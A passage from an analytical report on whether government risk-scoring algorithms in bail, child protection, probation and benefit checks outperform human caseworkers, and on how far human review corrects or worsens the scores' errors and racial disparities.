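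Dyevre and Shahvaroughi side with Lin and colleagues, and they are probably right about the usual working conditions of officials, who seldom learn promptly how their cases turned out. The experiments were unrealistic in other ways too, since participants saw only a few relevant facts, always in the same form, whereas a judge has to find them among police reports, victims' statements and informal assessments. That would make people look better at deciding than they are. But participants could not meet the defendant or ask questions, which may have made them look worse.

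The strongest evidence against unaided officials is a study of bail decisions in New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the differences between strict and lenient judges to compare their decisions with a machine-learning model. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. They were particularly likely to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In simulations, the model could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct.

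These gains are upper estimates from a simulation in which judges always follow the model. A later analysis of the same data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions only where such mistakes occurred improved results, but whether replacing every decision did so depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

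In interim data on 1,891 cases from Dane County, the judge did better than the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail, with no clear reduction in mistaken releases. For missed court dates, the judge was better if an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 1.63 times as much as a mistaken release. For new violent crime, the judge was better even if a mistaken release counted nearly three times as much as unnecessary bail. The score was not clearly better at any weighting they tried.

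The New York researchers built a model from local data and compared it with judges at the same release rate. Dane County instead used a simple points score, which recommended bail in 36% of the cases in the table, while the judge set it in 25%. A tool that recommends bail so much more often will usually recommend more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks people reasonably well. A higher threshold might have removed part of the difference. An agency should therefore compare its staff with the tool at the threshold it would actually use, and also at equal flagging rates, to tell a bad ranking from a bad threshold.

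### Consistency: how much depends on who gets the case

A risk tool gives the same score to two people with the same recorded facts, but officials often treat such people differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though the cases were assigned at random. Judges' decisions can also depend on the order of the cases. After a run of similar decisions, some judges seem to think the next one should go the other way, even though the cases are unrelated.

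Some of this variation reflects different values rather than mistakes. A strict judge may consider a new crime worse than needless detention, and a lenient judge may disagree. If judges differed only in their values, each strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus the next most dangerous people. But in New York, the additional people strict judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk, and many were less dangerous than people the same judges released.

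If two caseworkers in a benefit office each flag 100 of the same 1,000 applications, and their lists have only 30 names in common, 140 applicants' chances of an investigation depend on which caseworker opens the file. The office's statistics would not reveal the problem, because both caseworkers flag 10% of applications. The office could check for this with little effort by giving several caseworkers the same sample of old files and comparing their lists, without investigating the applicants again. This would show disagreement but not who was right, and caseworkers who all agreed could still be making the same mistake.

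### Bias in officials' own decisions

Experiments with written cases and studies of real courts have found signs that judges favour members of their own group or treat women more leniently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also list anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences the decision, and neglect of the base rate. Few of these studies measure how many wrong decisions result, so they show that officials are not neutral, but not that a given score would be fairer.

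Child protection has better evidence. In *Discrimination in Multiphase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) used the near-random assignment of hotline screeners and investigators in Michigan to compare Black and white children with the same potential for further maltreatment at home. Reports about Black children were roughly one and a half times as likely to end in foster care. Most of this difference came from investigators, who see a family after a screener accepts the report.

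The disparity was concentrated among children who would have suffered further maltreatment if they had stayed. Staff may therefore have left too many white children in dangerous homes, whether or not they also removed too many Black children. An agency that matched the rates only by placing fewer Black children in care could make things worse. The result also depends on the recorded outcome. If neighbours, teachers and doctors report Black families more readily, later reports will overstate the danger in those families.

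*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found smaller racial disparities when workers had access to a risk score, which suggests that their unaided decisions had contributed to the disparities. The evidence from the courts is mixed. In the New York simulations, the model could reduce racial disparities while also reducing misconduct or jailing. In Dane County, following the score alone would have led to especially many unnecessary bail decisions for non-white defendants. Amsterdam's unexpected results for its caseworkers suggest that an agency can't infer its own staff's biases from research done elsewhere.

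Removing the score may also leave many of its inputs in place. Guha (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, examined a child-welfare risk assessment that records subjective impressions, including whether parents cooperate with the agency. A caseworker who sees a frightened parent as uncooperative can make that family look riskier with or without a score. A statistical model may give that impression a fixed weight, whereas another caseworker might question it or give it even more weight.

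### What an official knows that the file omits

Defenders of human judgement reply that these comparisons often measure the wrong thing. A probation officer may supervise a low-risk person closely because that person needs help finding a home, and a welfare officer may leave a small error alone because the claimant is dying. A study that counts only reoffending or overpayments would record both decisions as mistakes. This objection is weaker for bail than for casework because the law gives bail judges a narrow task, which is partly why researchers often study bail.

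In child protection, the law can require a response that a prediction would not support. *Better Together?* explains that screening depends heavily on the caller's present concerns, some of which carry a legal duty to follow up. A family with a clean record may therefore need a visit today, while a long history of reports may not justify one on its own. Researchers who judged screeners only by how closely their decisions followed a family's predicted long-term risk would miss much of the job. Another aim can excuse a departure from the score only if the official can name it, because "experience" does not explain why two similar families received different treatment.

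Officials may also know something relevant that no database contains, but such knowledge does not always help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States who could depart from a score's recommendation. About 10% of them did better than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and the rest did worse. The better and worse judges had similar years of experience and used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information.

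The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predicted a lot. They also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of a released defendant who had been rearrested for serious violence, they jailed more low-risk people in unrelated cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct among those they released. In a survey, the less accurate judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The more accurate judges paid more attention to mental health, addiction and whether a person could afford bail. These judges saw a risk score, so officials without one may make these mistakes more or less often, but the kinds of mistake do not depend on having a score.

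The New York researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, and the model decided better than the judges did. Whatever the judges added to those facts made their decisions worse on average. But the best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than a similar model of their own decisions. A judge's age, politics and experience hardly help to identify these judges, although former law enforcement officers were much less common among them.

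Caseworkers can also ask applicants questions. If an applicant has two addresses on record, a model can only raise or lower a score, but a caseworker can phone and learn that the applicant left a violent partner and is staying with a friend. Asking helps when the answer is relevant to the decision and the caseworker can check it. It adds error when the caseworker judges the person's tone or nervousness instead of the answer, or when only people who already seem suspicious have to explain themselves.

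Asking people for information also takes time, and busy officials may use much less information than they have. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a simple rule with two factors best matched the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants, and research in two British courts found a similar pattern. Simple rules can work well, but an agency that withdraws a score so that staff can consider each person's whole situation should check that they do.

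### Whether there are enough caseworkers

Caseworkers need enough time to decide without a score. In the invented benefit office, a score reduces 1,000 applications a week to 121 that need a closer look. At ten minutes each, reading those 121 takes about 20 hours. Reading all 1,000 takes about 167 hours, a full week's work for four or five people. If the office has only two people for the job, each application gets less than four and a half minutes. The caseworker-only process may then work much worse than it did when the agency tested it with volunteers who had time to think.

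The probation service in England and Wales has a serious shortage of officers. It supervised 241,540 people in March 2025, according to Inside Time's *Probation Service standards have declined, says watchdog*. The National Audit Office found that the service had 79% of the probation officers it was supposed to have, a shortfall of 1,479. These officers handle the riskier offenders and were working at 118% of capacity on average. The share of staff with four years' experience or less had risen from 28% to 38% since 2021, and training a new officer takes up to 27 months.

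In 2024, inspectors judged that staff had adequately assessed the risk of harm in only 28% of cases, down from 60% in 2018–19. This figure measures the quality of the work on file, not the accuracy of the predictions, since a careless assessment can still turn out right. It also doesn't show how well officials decide without scores, because probation staff in England and Wales already use OASys, a structured assessment that includes statistical estimates of reoffending. The decline happened with those tools in place, so having a score did not protect the service from the effects of too few staff.

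HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) links weak risk assessment to vacancies, inexperience, high workloads and overly theoretical training. It also describes staff who failed to use the information they had, or could not get information from the police and other agencies. Overworked officials are therefore less able to do what might make them better than a model, such as asking another question or noticing that an explanation does not fit.

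Caseworkers in American child protection are often inexperienced too, and Guha reports that they have been in their positions for less than two years on average. Angelova and colleagues found that longer-serving judges were not noticeably better, so experience alone may not solve the problem. But new caseworkers also have to learn the law, the local services and how to talk to families, which affect more than the accuracy of their predictions.

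Kentucky officials use a tool as well as their own judgement to screen reports of child abuse. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, a 2026 memorandum, describes a Structured Decision Making tool that applies set criteria to the allegations and recommends a decision. Staff can then consult others before making the final one. The tool is closer to a checklist than to a statistical risk score, and many agencies that say they rely on professional judgement use something similar. A fair evaluation of a new score would compare it with this existing mixture of rules and judgement.

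The memorandum lists common criticisms of the process: the criteria are narrower than the law, staff do not link repeated reports about a child, and screening for neglect fails to distinguish it from poverty. Better record-keeping or a model that searches past reports could help staff link them, but neither would settle which reports the law requires the state to accept. A model might even worsen the confusion of neglect with poverty if it treated dependence on public services as a sign of danger. The study was meant to describe the process and count reports, not to establish how often screeners were wrong, so it cannot show whether a score would improve their decisions.

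Agencies can improve caseworkers' decisions without a model, for instance by telling staff how their cases turned out, having colleagues assess the same files independently, or reducing caseloads. In English probation, inspectors revisited two regions after managers had begun to concentrate on public protection. Both regions scored better for keeping people safe, but neither reached a sufficient standard.

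## What human review of a score can and cannot correct

A caseworker who sees a risk score can follow its recommendation or override it. When someone finds a fault in the tool, officials often reply that a person makes the final decision. That is reassuring only if the person would notice the fault and act on it.

To correct a mistaken score, a caseworker needs a reason to doubt it, usually a fact that the tool lacked or got wrong. They also need time to check that fact and the authority to act on it. Someone must later find out how the cases ended, or the agency can't tell good overrides from bad ones. Review can fail at any of these points. Some caseworkers accept a tool's output without checking it enough (automation bias), while others ignore it even when it is useful (algorithm aversion).

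### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Agencies often ask staff to review only the cases that the tool has flagged. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 200 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the groups are the same size. What is left after the review depends on how many wrong flags the staff clear in each group:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged by the tool | 200 | 100 | 2 to 1 |
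| Left if staff clear half in each group | 100 | 50 | 2 to 1 |
| Left if staff clear 75% in A and 50% in B | 50 | 50 | 1 to 1 |
| Left if staff clear 40% in A and 60% in B | 120 | 40 | 3 to 1 |

If staff clear half of the wrong flags in each group, they spare 150 people a needless investigation, but people in group A are still twice as likely to face one. To remove the difference, staff would have to clear wrong flags much more often in group A. They can't tell this from the files, because wrong flags look the same in both groups. If they are slightly more willing to believe a suspicion about group A, the review makes the inequality worse. Even careful staff find none of the cases the tool missed, because they never open those files.

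The British checks on Universal Credit advances come close to the second row, because staff refused flagged requests from UK and non-UK nationals at about the same rate. The review therefore did not offset the model's more frequent flags on non-UK nationals. It also could not undo the delay for people whom staff cleared.

A manual step did not prevent indirect discrimination at DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants. DUO used a risk score to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home but still lived with their parents, and staff then chose whom to visit. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid names this process among the cases that led to closer supervision of government algorithms. To find out what the manual step contributed, an agency has to record the score and the staff's choice for every case and compare groups before and after that choice.

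In Michigan, an automated system searched unemployment claims for fraud from 2013 to 2015, partly by looking for discrepancies between what claimants and employers reported. When the state later reviewed the results, it found that most of the fraud findings the computer made alone were wrong, as were more than two-fifths of those in which staff took some part. The lower error rate may mean that staff caught some mistakes, but the cases that reached them may have been different from the start, so the comparison does not show how much their review helped. Even with human involvement, such a process can wrongly accuse people on a large scale.

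### What screeners did when the score was wrong

Researchers can rarely test whether caseworkers notice a wrong score, because showing them false scores about real children would be unethical. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created such a test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses it to study how the county's hotline screeners made decisions.

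The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, estimates how likely a child is to be placed outside the home and how likely someone is to report the child again. Screeners see the highest result for any child in the report, as a score from 1 to 20. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". A screener can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

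For some families, the software's database queries returned zeros where there should have been a record, so the screen showed the wrong score, though most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score on the screen with a recalculated one for 11,802 reports. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families with an open investigation, because screeners had no choice to make on those.

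The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose recalculated score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Caseworkers did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label on screen, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

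The investigations that followed suggest the screeners had often been right. Among investigated reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose true score was higher, compared with 15% of the others.

When the displayed score was too high but below the highest range, screeners investigated the family about as often as families who really had that score. In the highest range they hesitated more, but still investigated over half of the families mistakenly labeled mandatory. The review therefore protected children whose danger the tool had understated much better than it protected families whose danger had been overstated.

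The findings cover only errors in which the score differed from what the software should have calculated. In those cases, the correct facts were still in the county's database, where screeners could look them up. The same screeners might not notice an error in the records themselves, because both they and the model would be using the same incorrect information.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners did well. They heard the call and could read the family's full record. They had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a file without a score. New staff who have always worked with scores may not be as good at this. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they did not need to open the original records.

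### Racial disparity in Allegheny County

Research on the same tool is often cited as evidence that caseworkers reduce racial disparities. The original 2022 paper by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues relied on data that the county later said contained errors. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations with corrected data. These are the shares of children whose reports led to an investigation, or would have done:

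| | Black children | White children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, simulated | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

If the county had investigated every report that the tool rated as high-risk, the difference would have been more than twice as large. Screeners prevented most of that extra disparity, but they did not correct the existing one, since the difference was almost the same as before the tool. A reader who sees only the bottom two rows could easily conclude that the county had become fairer.

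The simulated investigation rate, 58% of all children, is also higher than the screeners' rate, but this accounts for only part of the difference in percentage points. Even at the stricter threshold for the mandatory label, the tool would have selected 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. Black children would have been 56% more likely than white children to be selected, compared with 16% more likely under the screeners' decisions.

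The corrected data also reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. In the new analysis, the tool was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show which is more accurate. They also doubt the comparison itself, because an investigation affects whether a child is later placed in care and screeners are not trying to predict the same thing as the tool.

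### Trials that compare officials with and without a score

*Better Together?* reports a trial with a randomised control group, which the Allegheny studies lacked. It took place in a large county in Colorado, where teams of about five caseworkers decide each morning which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have a score available to the team or not. The score, again from 1 to 20, estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

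The researchers compared children's hospital records, which the tool did not use, rather than checking whether decisions matched the score. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the group without them (about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17). If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about 7% of such trials. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, and the corresponding probability was just under 5%. The researchers had named the six kinds of visit in advance, but not this way of combining them, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. In 11% of the cases assigned to have a score, the score failed to load, and those children did no better than the children without scores, which makes it more likely that the score itself caused the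 improvement.

The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and high-scoring children were no more likely to be among them. Their notes suggest that they spent more of the discussion on things the score could not show, such as who lived in the household and what had changed since the last report. Because the score already summarised the family's history, they may have had more time to discuss the new allegation. If so, an agency could not detect the benefit by measuring how often staff agree with the tool.

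The results on race are much weaker. Without a score, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk far more often than other children with similar risk, and with a score this difference almost disappeared. But only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. An earlier draft also reported a highly significant result on whether harm became more equal between groups, but that result came from an error in how a statistics program handled the calculation. The corrected differences could be due to chance.

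*Better Together?* concludes that caseworkers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. That conclusion rests on estimates, because the county could not legally or practically leave the decisions to the tool. The study belongs to a research programme led in part by the tool's main developer, although two other economists carried it out.

In another trial, officials did respond to high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave their families more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Fewer new reports of maltreatment followed, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities had grown.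 Fewer reports are a good sign, but reports would probably fall even if some placements were unnecessary, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting.

Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight American states and found that using risk scoring tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment cases by only around 1% on average. The reduction was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. This counts against the fear that scores always expose minorities to more intervention, but it doesn't show whether the unconfirmed cases were harmless.

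### Listening to caseworkers discuss the score

These studies show the results of decisions but little about how staff reached them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined that process in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, using recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some of the reports, chosen at random, went to teams that could see a risk score. The tool resembled the one in the other Colorado county and used 460 facts from past records, but nothing from the new report.

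The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, with a range of one to 40 minutes. They read the family's history, then the new report, and then discussed what to do. They looked up the score only after reaching a first decision, as the county had instructed.

When the score agreed with the caseworkers, they noted it and moved on. One said the score and the decision made sense together, and another said a low score sounded about right. The researchers did not see anyone question a score that supported the team's view, so a wrong score could go unnoticed whenever the team had made the same mistake.

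Middling scores meant little to the teams. One team, unsure about a complicated report, looked up the score and found an 8, which they thought only reflected their own uncertainty. A caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another described such scores as useless. This was partly a misunderstanding. The scale ranks children by risk, and most ranks correspond to a low risk. In Douglas County, a child with a score below 9 had a less than 5% chance of being placed outside the home, and even a child with a score of 20 had only a 35% chance. A 12 therefore does not mean that the arguments for and against an investigation are evenly balanced. The screen also showed the percentages, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

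Extreme scores attracted more attention, but teams usually explained away those that conflicted with their own judgment. Some caseworkers said that the tool relied too heavily on the past. One team decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the old concerns. Others thought the tool gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it could not reflect a family's circumstances, such as a social worker already visiting.

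Some of these reasons were good. The tool did not take into account what the caller had just said, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could receive a score of 1. Other reasons were based on mistakes about the tool. Caseworkers expected a high score when a parent had a criminal record, but the model did not use those records. All of them had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the material or did not know which records the tool used. A caseworker who does not know what is in the score can't tell whether a fact is new or already counted.

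The researchers found only two reports where a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided against investigating possible physical abuse because important information was missing. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker persuaded the others to take the child's cuts more seriously. In the other, a report of sexual abuse, the team had seen no need for a new investigation because an earlier report was still open. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues in charge of the earlier report and proposed combining the two. Both changes led to more scrutiny of the family.

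Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between the scores and the decisions, but with so few reports, this is weaker evidence than the conversations. Their estimate is consistent with a ten-point higher score nearly doubling the odds of an investigation or cutting them by more than half. The recordings also date from soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew researchers would study them.

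In both Colorado studies, staff mostly did not do what the score suggested, yet children's health seems to have improved in the hospital-records trial. The timing of the score may explain why. In that trial, the team heard the new allegation and looked at the score before deliberating, so the score could influence which questions they asked. In Douglas County, staff had already made up their minds when they saw it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but an agency could do so cheaply by showing the score earlier to some teams than to others.

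### Probation officers and the coin toss

The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a reoffending score whose software contained errors for years. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid quotes a training podcast that urged the service's officers not to push the score aside, saying their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. If an officer thought the risk was medium but OxRec rated it low, the podcast said the officer could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the medium category and adjust their judgement accordingly.

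The claim about the coin exaggerates the modest advantage that formulas usually have over experts, and OxRec had performed worse on Dutch offenders than on Swedish ones. Officers who believed the podcast had little reason to trust their own doubts, even though these were the only protection against the faulty software.

Other parts of the process also encouraged officers to rely on the score. They had to enter their final judgement immediately after the software showed the score, which the Inspectorate saw as an anchoring risk. Officers could depart from the score but had to give reasons. The five officers the inspectors interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, meant they had to think and explain less, and could be decisive when they were in doubt. Some also said that they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could disagree with the score.

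In 2023 and 2024, the officers' judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. For the scores used on men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the figure was 82.1%. Officers and a reasonable tool would often agree anyway, so these figures do not prove automation bias. To measure the tool's influence, the service would have had to ask some officers for a judgement before they saw the score. A statistical analysis by researchers at VU Amsterdam found that OxRec and the person's criminal record had the most influence on the final judgement, and that OxRec was the most important factor for violent reoffending. The researchers did not consider OxRec decisive for reoffending in general.

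The remaining 22% amounts to about 9,600 disagreements a year. Officers gave reasons for each, and reviewing them together might have revealed the worst software error, which had swapped the formulas for prisoners and everyone else. If officers often raised the category for prisoners and lowered it for other people, a simple table of disagreements would have shown the pattern. An officer reviewing a single file could not have seen it, because a score that seems a little low for one prisoner is not unusual.

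### When overriding makes the decision worse

Overrides help only if officials are right more often than the tool when the two disagree. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied were not, but about a tenth were, so a ban on overrides would have prevented mistakes but also excluded useful knowledge.

Overrides can also increase inequality. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced a risk score. Judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. An even-handed score would not have prevented this, because the inequality arose from how judges decided when to follow it.

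*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to start an investigation, even at the same score. Cases with the same score may therefore be treated differently, and an agency's use of the tool may change when experienced staff leave. The finding does not show which group's decisions were right.

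Experiments outside public agencies also give reason for caution. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were initially better than the system, and to worsen them when the system was better. *Better Together?* describes its results as consistent with this, since the caseworkers had information that the tool lacked and knew what went into the score. An agency that adopts a score because its staff predict poorly should therefore not expect the same staff to be good at correcting it.

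In an experiment on human oversight published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave professionals recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system for hiring and lending decisions. The professionals followed both about equally often. Hiring and lending differ from casework, but the difficulty is the same as in the invented example with 200 and 100 wrong flags, because discrimination is a pattern across many cases and reviewers see one at a time.

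Ben Green went further in a 2022 review of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that a promise of human oversight can make a flawed tool seem acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it. The Allegheny and Colorado results show that review can work under good conditions, so his conclusion is too pessimistic for some child protection teams. But his demand for evidence is reasonable, because the conditions in those counties were unusual. Screeners there could see the full records and depart from the score, and in Colorado they also decided in groups. A benefit officer working alone through a long queue has fewer of these advantages.

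### Why officials both trust and ignore a score

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to differences in the work to explain why one group of officials relies too much on a score while another hardly considers it. People are more likely to rely on a machine when tasks are complex and time is short. They are more likely to reject one after seeing it repeat a mistake, or when they have no control over it and can't see how it works. Most research on automation bias comes from tasks such as flying a plane or making a diagnosis, where the person could in principle check the facts. Algorithm aversion appears mainly in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best tool is often wrong and its failures are easy to remember.

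Both tendencies can occur in the same office. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research on a child welfare risk assessment that came without guidance on how to combine the score with professional judgement. Some workers manipulated the tool, while others escalated cases involving families they would probably not have considered at risk without it.

In the Douglas County conversations, caseworkers too easily accepted scores that agreed with them and dismissed scores that disagreed. The conversations suggest that one person can do both within an hour. Either way, caseworkers kept their original decision, which saved time and avoided an argument. Scores used this way increase caseworkers' confidence without making their decisions much more accurate.

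Fear of blame pushes caseworkers mostly towards stricter decisions. A caseworker who leaves a family with a score of 20 alone can be blamed if the child is later hurt, because the score is in the file, but hardly anyone will question an investigation of a harmless family. In one Douglas County meeting, the team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision not to investigate because of the score. This fear would help explain why both of the decisions that changed in that county led to more scrutiny, and why Allegheny's screeners corrected scores that were too low more readily than scores that were too high. An agency that mainly wants to protect people from wrongful suspicion should expect less from human review than one that mainly wants to avoid missing a danger.

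The agency can influence how staff use the score. It can require them to record a judgement before they see the score, which limits anchoring and leaves a record of what the score changed. It can show a percentage instead of a rank and list the information the tool lacks next to the percentage. It can also require officers to give a reason whether they accept or reject a high score, so that neither choice is easier. Hiding the score, as the British benefits department does with requests for advances, prevents staff from relying on it, but they then have to find the problem in the file without knowing which details produced the score.

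### Checking whether the overrides are right

Since caseworkers seldom learn how their cases turned out, the agency has to check their overrides. Suppose a benefit office's tool flags 1,000 claims, and caseworkers clear 400 and send 600 for investigation. A second team then investigates a random 100 of the cleared claims, without knowing they were cleared, and the office compares the results with those for a random 100 of the 600 claims. If 5 of the cleared claims and 40 of the others contain an error, the caseworkers are good at recognizing which flagged claims are correct. If the numbers are 28 and 32, they are clearing claims almost at random, and the review costs money but protects people with correct claims hardly more than people whose claims contain errors.

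The office should make the same comparison for each large group of claimants. If cleared claims from men contain errors much more often than cleared claims from women, caseworkers are clearing men's claims too easily or being too strict with women. Like the checks on caseworkers who see no score, this comparison burdens honest people and misses prejudices that both teams share. It also leaves out claims that the tool never flagged, so the office needs a separate random sample of those.

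Outcomes are harder to use in probation and child protection because the decision changes them, but the agency can still count overrides each month and check whether they cluster around one group, office or kind of case. A cluster does not show whether the score or the caseworkers are wrong, but it helps the agency choose which cases to examine.

| Error | Can review catch it? | Under what conditions |
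|---|---|---|
| The tool used a wrong fact, and the right one is on record | Often, especially if the score is too low | Staff open the original records and have time to read them |
| The tool lacks a recent or unrecorded fact | Often | Staff know what the score leaves out and can check the new fact |
| The tool wrongly flags someone | Sometimes, but only after the flag has caused a delay | Staff can clear the person without fear of blame |
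| The tool misses a case | Not if staff see only flagged cases | Staff also examine unflagged cases, some of them at random |
| The tool wrongly flags one group more often | Rarely | The agency compares wrong flags by group, before and after review |
| The formula is wrong for a whole category of people | Hardly ever from single files | The agency analyses overrides and outcomes together |
| The records or labels contain a bias that staff share | No | Someone compares the decisions with an independent measure of harm or error |
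| Staff override the score more readily for some people | No, because the review causes it | The agency compares overrides by group, and a second team checks a sample without seeing the first decision |

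## When to stop, and what replaces a withdrawn tool

If neither retraining nor human review removes a fault, an agency can withdraw the tool. Ideally, it would first test the tool against whatever would replace it. Few public cases include such a test, and even fewer agencies have measured whether their decisions improved afterwards.

### How withdrawal comes about

Johnson and colleagues divide the campaigns they studied into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. People find out that an agency uses an algorithm or that the algorithm does harm. They collect evidence, publicise it and argue with the agency. Then the agency, a court or a legislature decides, and the last phase covers winding down the tool. The phases can overlap or repeat.

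Publicity often speeds up the decision to stop. Oregon had been piloting a child protection tool for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story and a US senator asked about racial bias. The state decided to stop two weeks after the story. Court cases took years. In Idaho, the lawyers for people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to secure a settlement. Owners withdrew most of the abandoned tools voluntarily, and few explained why in public.

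Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand that governments had mostly paused, cancelled or banned in advance. These were the most common factors, and several could apply to the same system:

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency's or politicians' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
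| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |

The 31 cases in the first row include any official doubt about whether a system did its job, not just doubts based on a performance test. Neither study counts how often an agency compared a tool with its caseworkers. Only nine of the systems ended after a pilot or test, while 31 were already in use. One of the exceptions is the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which asked outsiders to evaluate a predictive policing system during a trial and drew on their review when it decided not to adopt the system.

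The researchers found their cases largely through experts, press reports and public documents, so they probably missed tools that agencies dropped quietly. They also had no comparable list of tools that survived similar criticism. The figures therefore can't show how much a newspaper story increases the chance of withdrawal. An agency also can't learn from a critical story, even an accurate one, whether its caseworkers would do better than the tool.

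### Sweden: four ways of checking one benefit

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays parents who stay home from work to look after a sick child. Since 2008 it has checked their claims using certificates, random checks, a machine-learning model and employers' data. Arnek and Lovén (2018), who were analysts at the agency, describe the first three in *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning*.

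From July 2008 to December 2012, every parent had to get the nursery or school to sign a certificate of absence. The government abolished the certificate because of the paperwork. Instead, the agency was supposed to check about 5% of claims at random, nearly 200,000 a year, and develop a risk profile. It piloted the profile in 2013 and 2014 and then came to rely on it. Random checks fell from 93,150 in 2013 to 1,065 in 2017, when the profile selected about 95% of the claims checked.

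The agency found errors for 64% to 70% of the people the profile selected, compared with 31% to 35% of randomly selected claims. This comparison makes the profile look better than it was, because it sets people, who often had several claims checked, against single claims. In the pilot, staff checked about five claims per person. If a third of all claims contained an error and the errors were unrelated, 87% of people with five randomly selected claims would have at least one error. Errors probably cluster among certain people, so the real share would be lower, but the comparison is still weak evidence that the profile did better than random selection.

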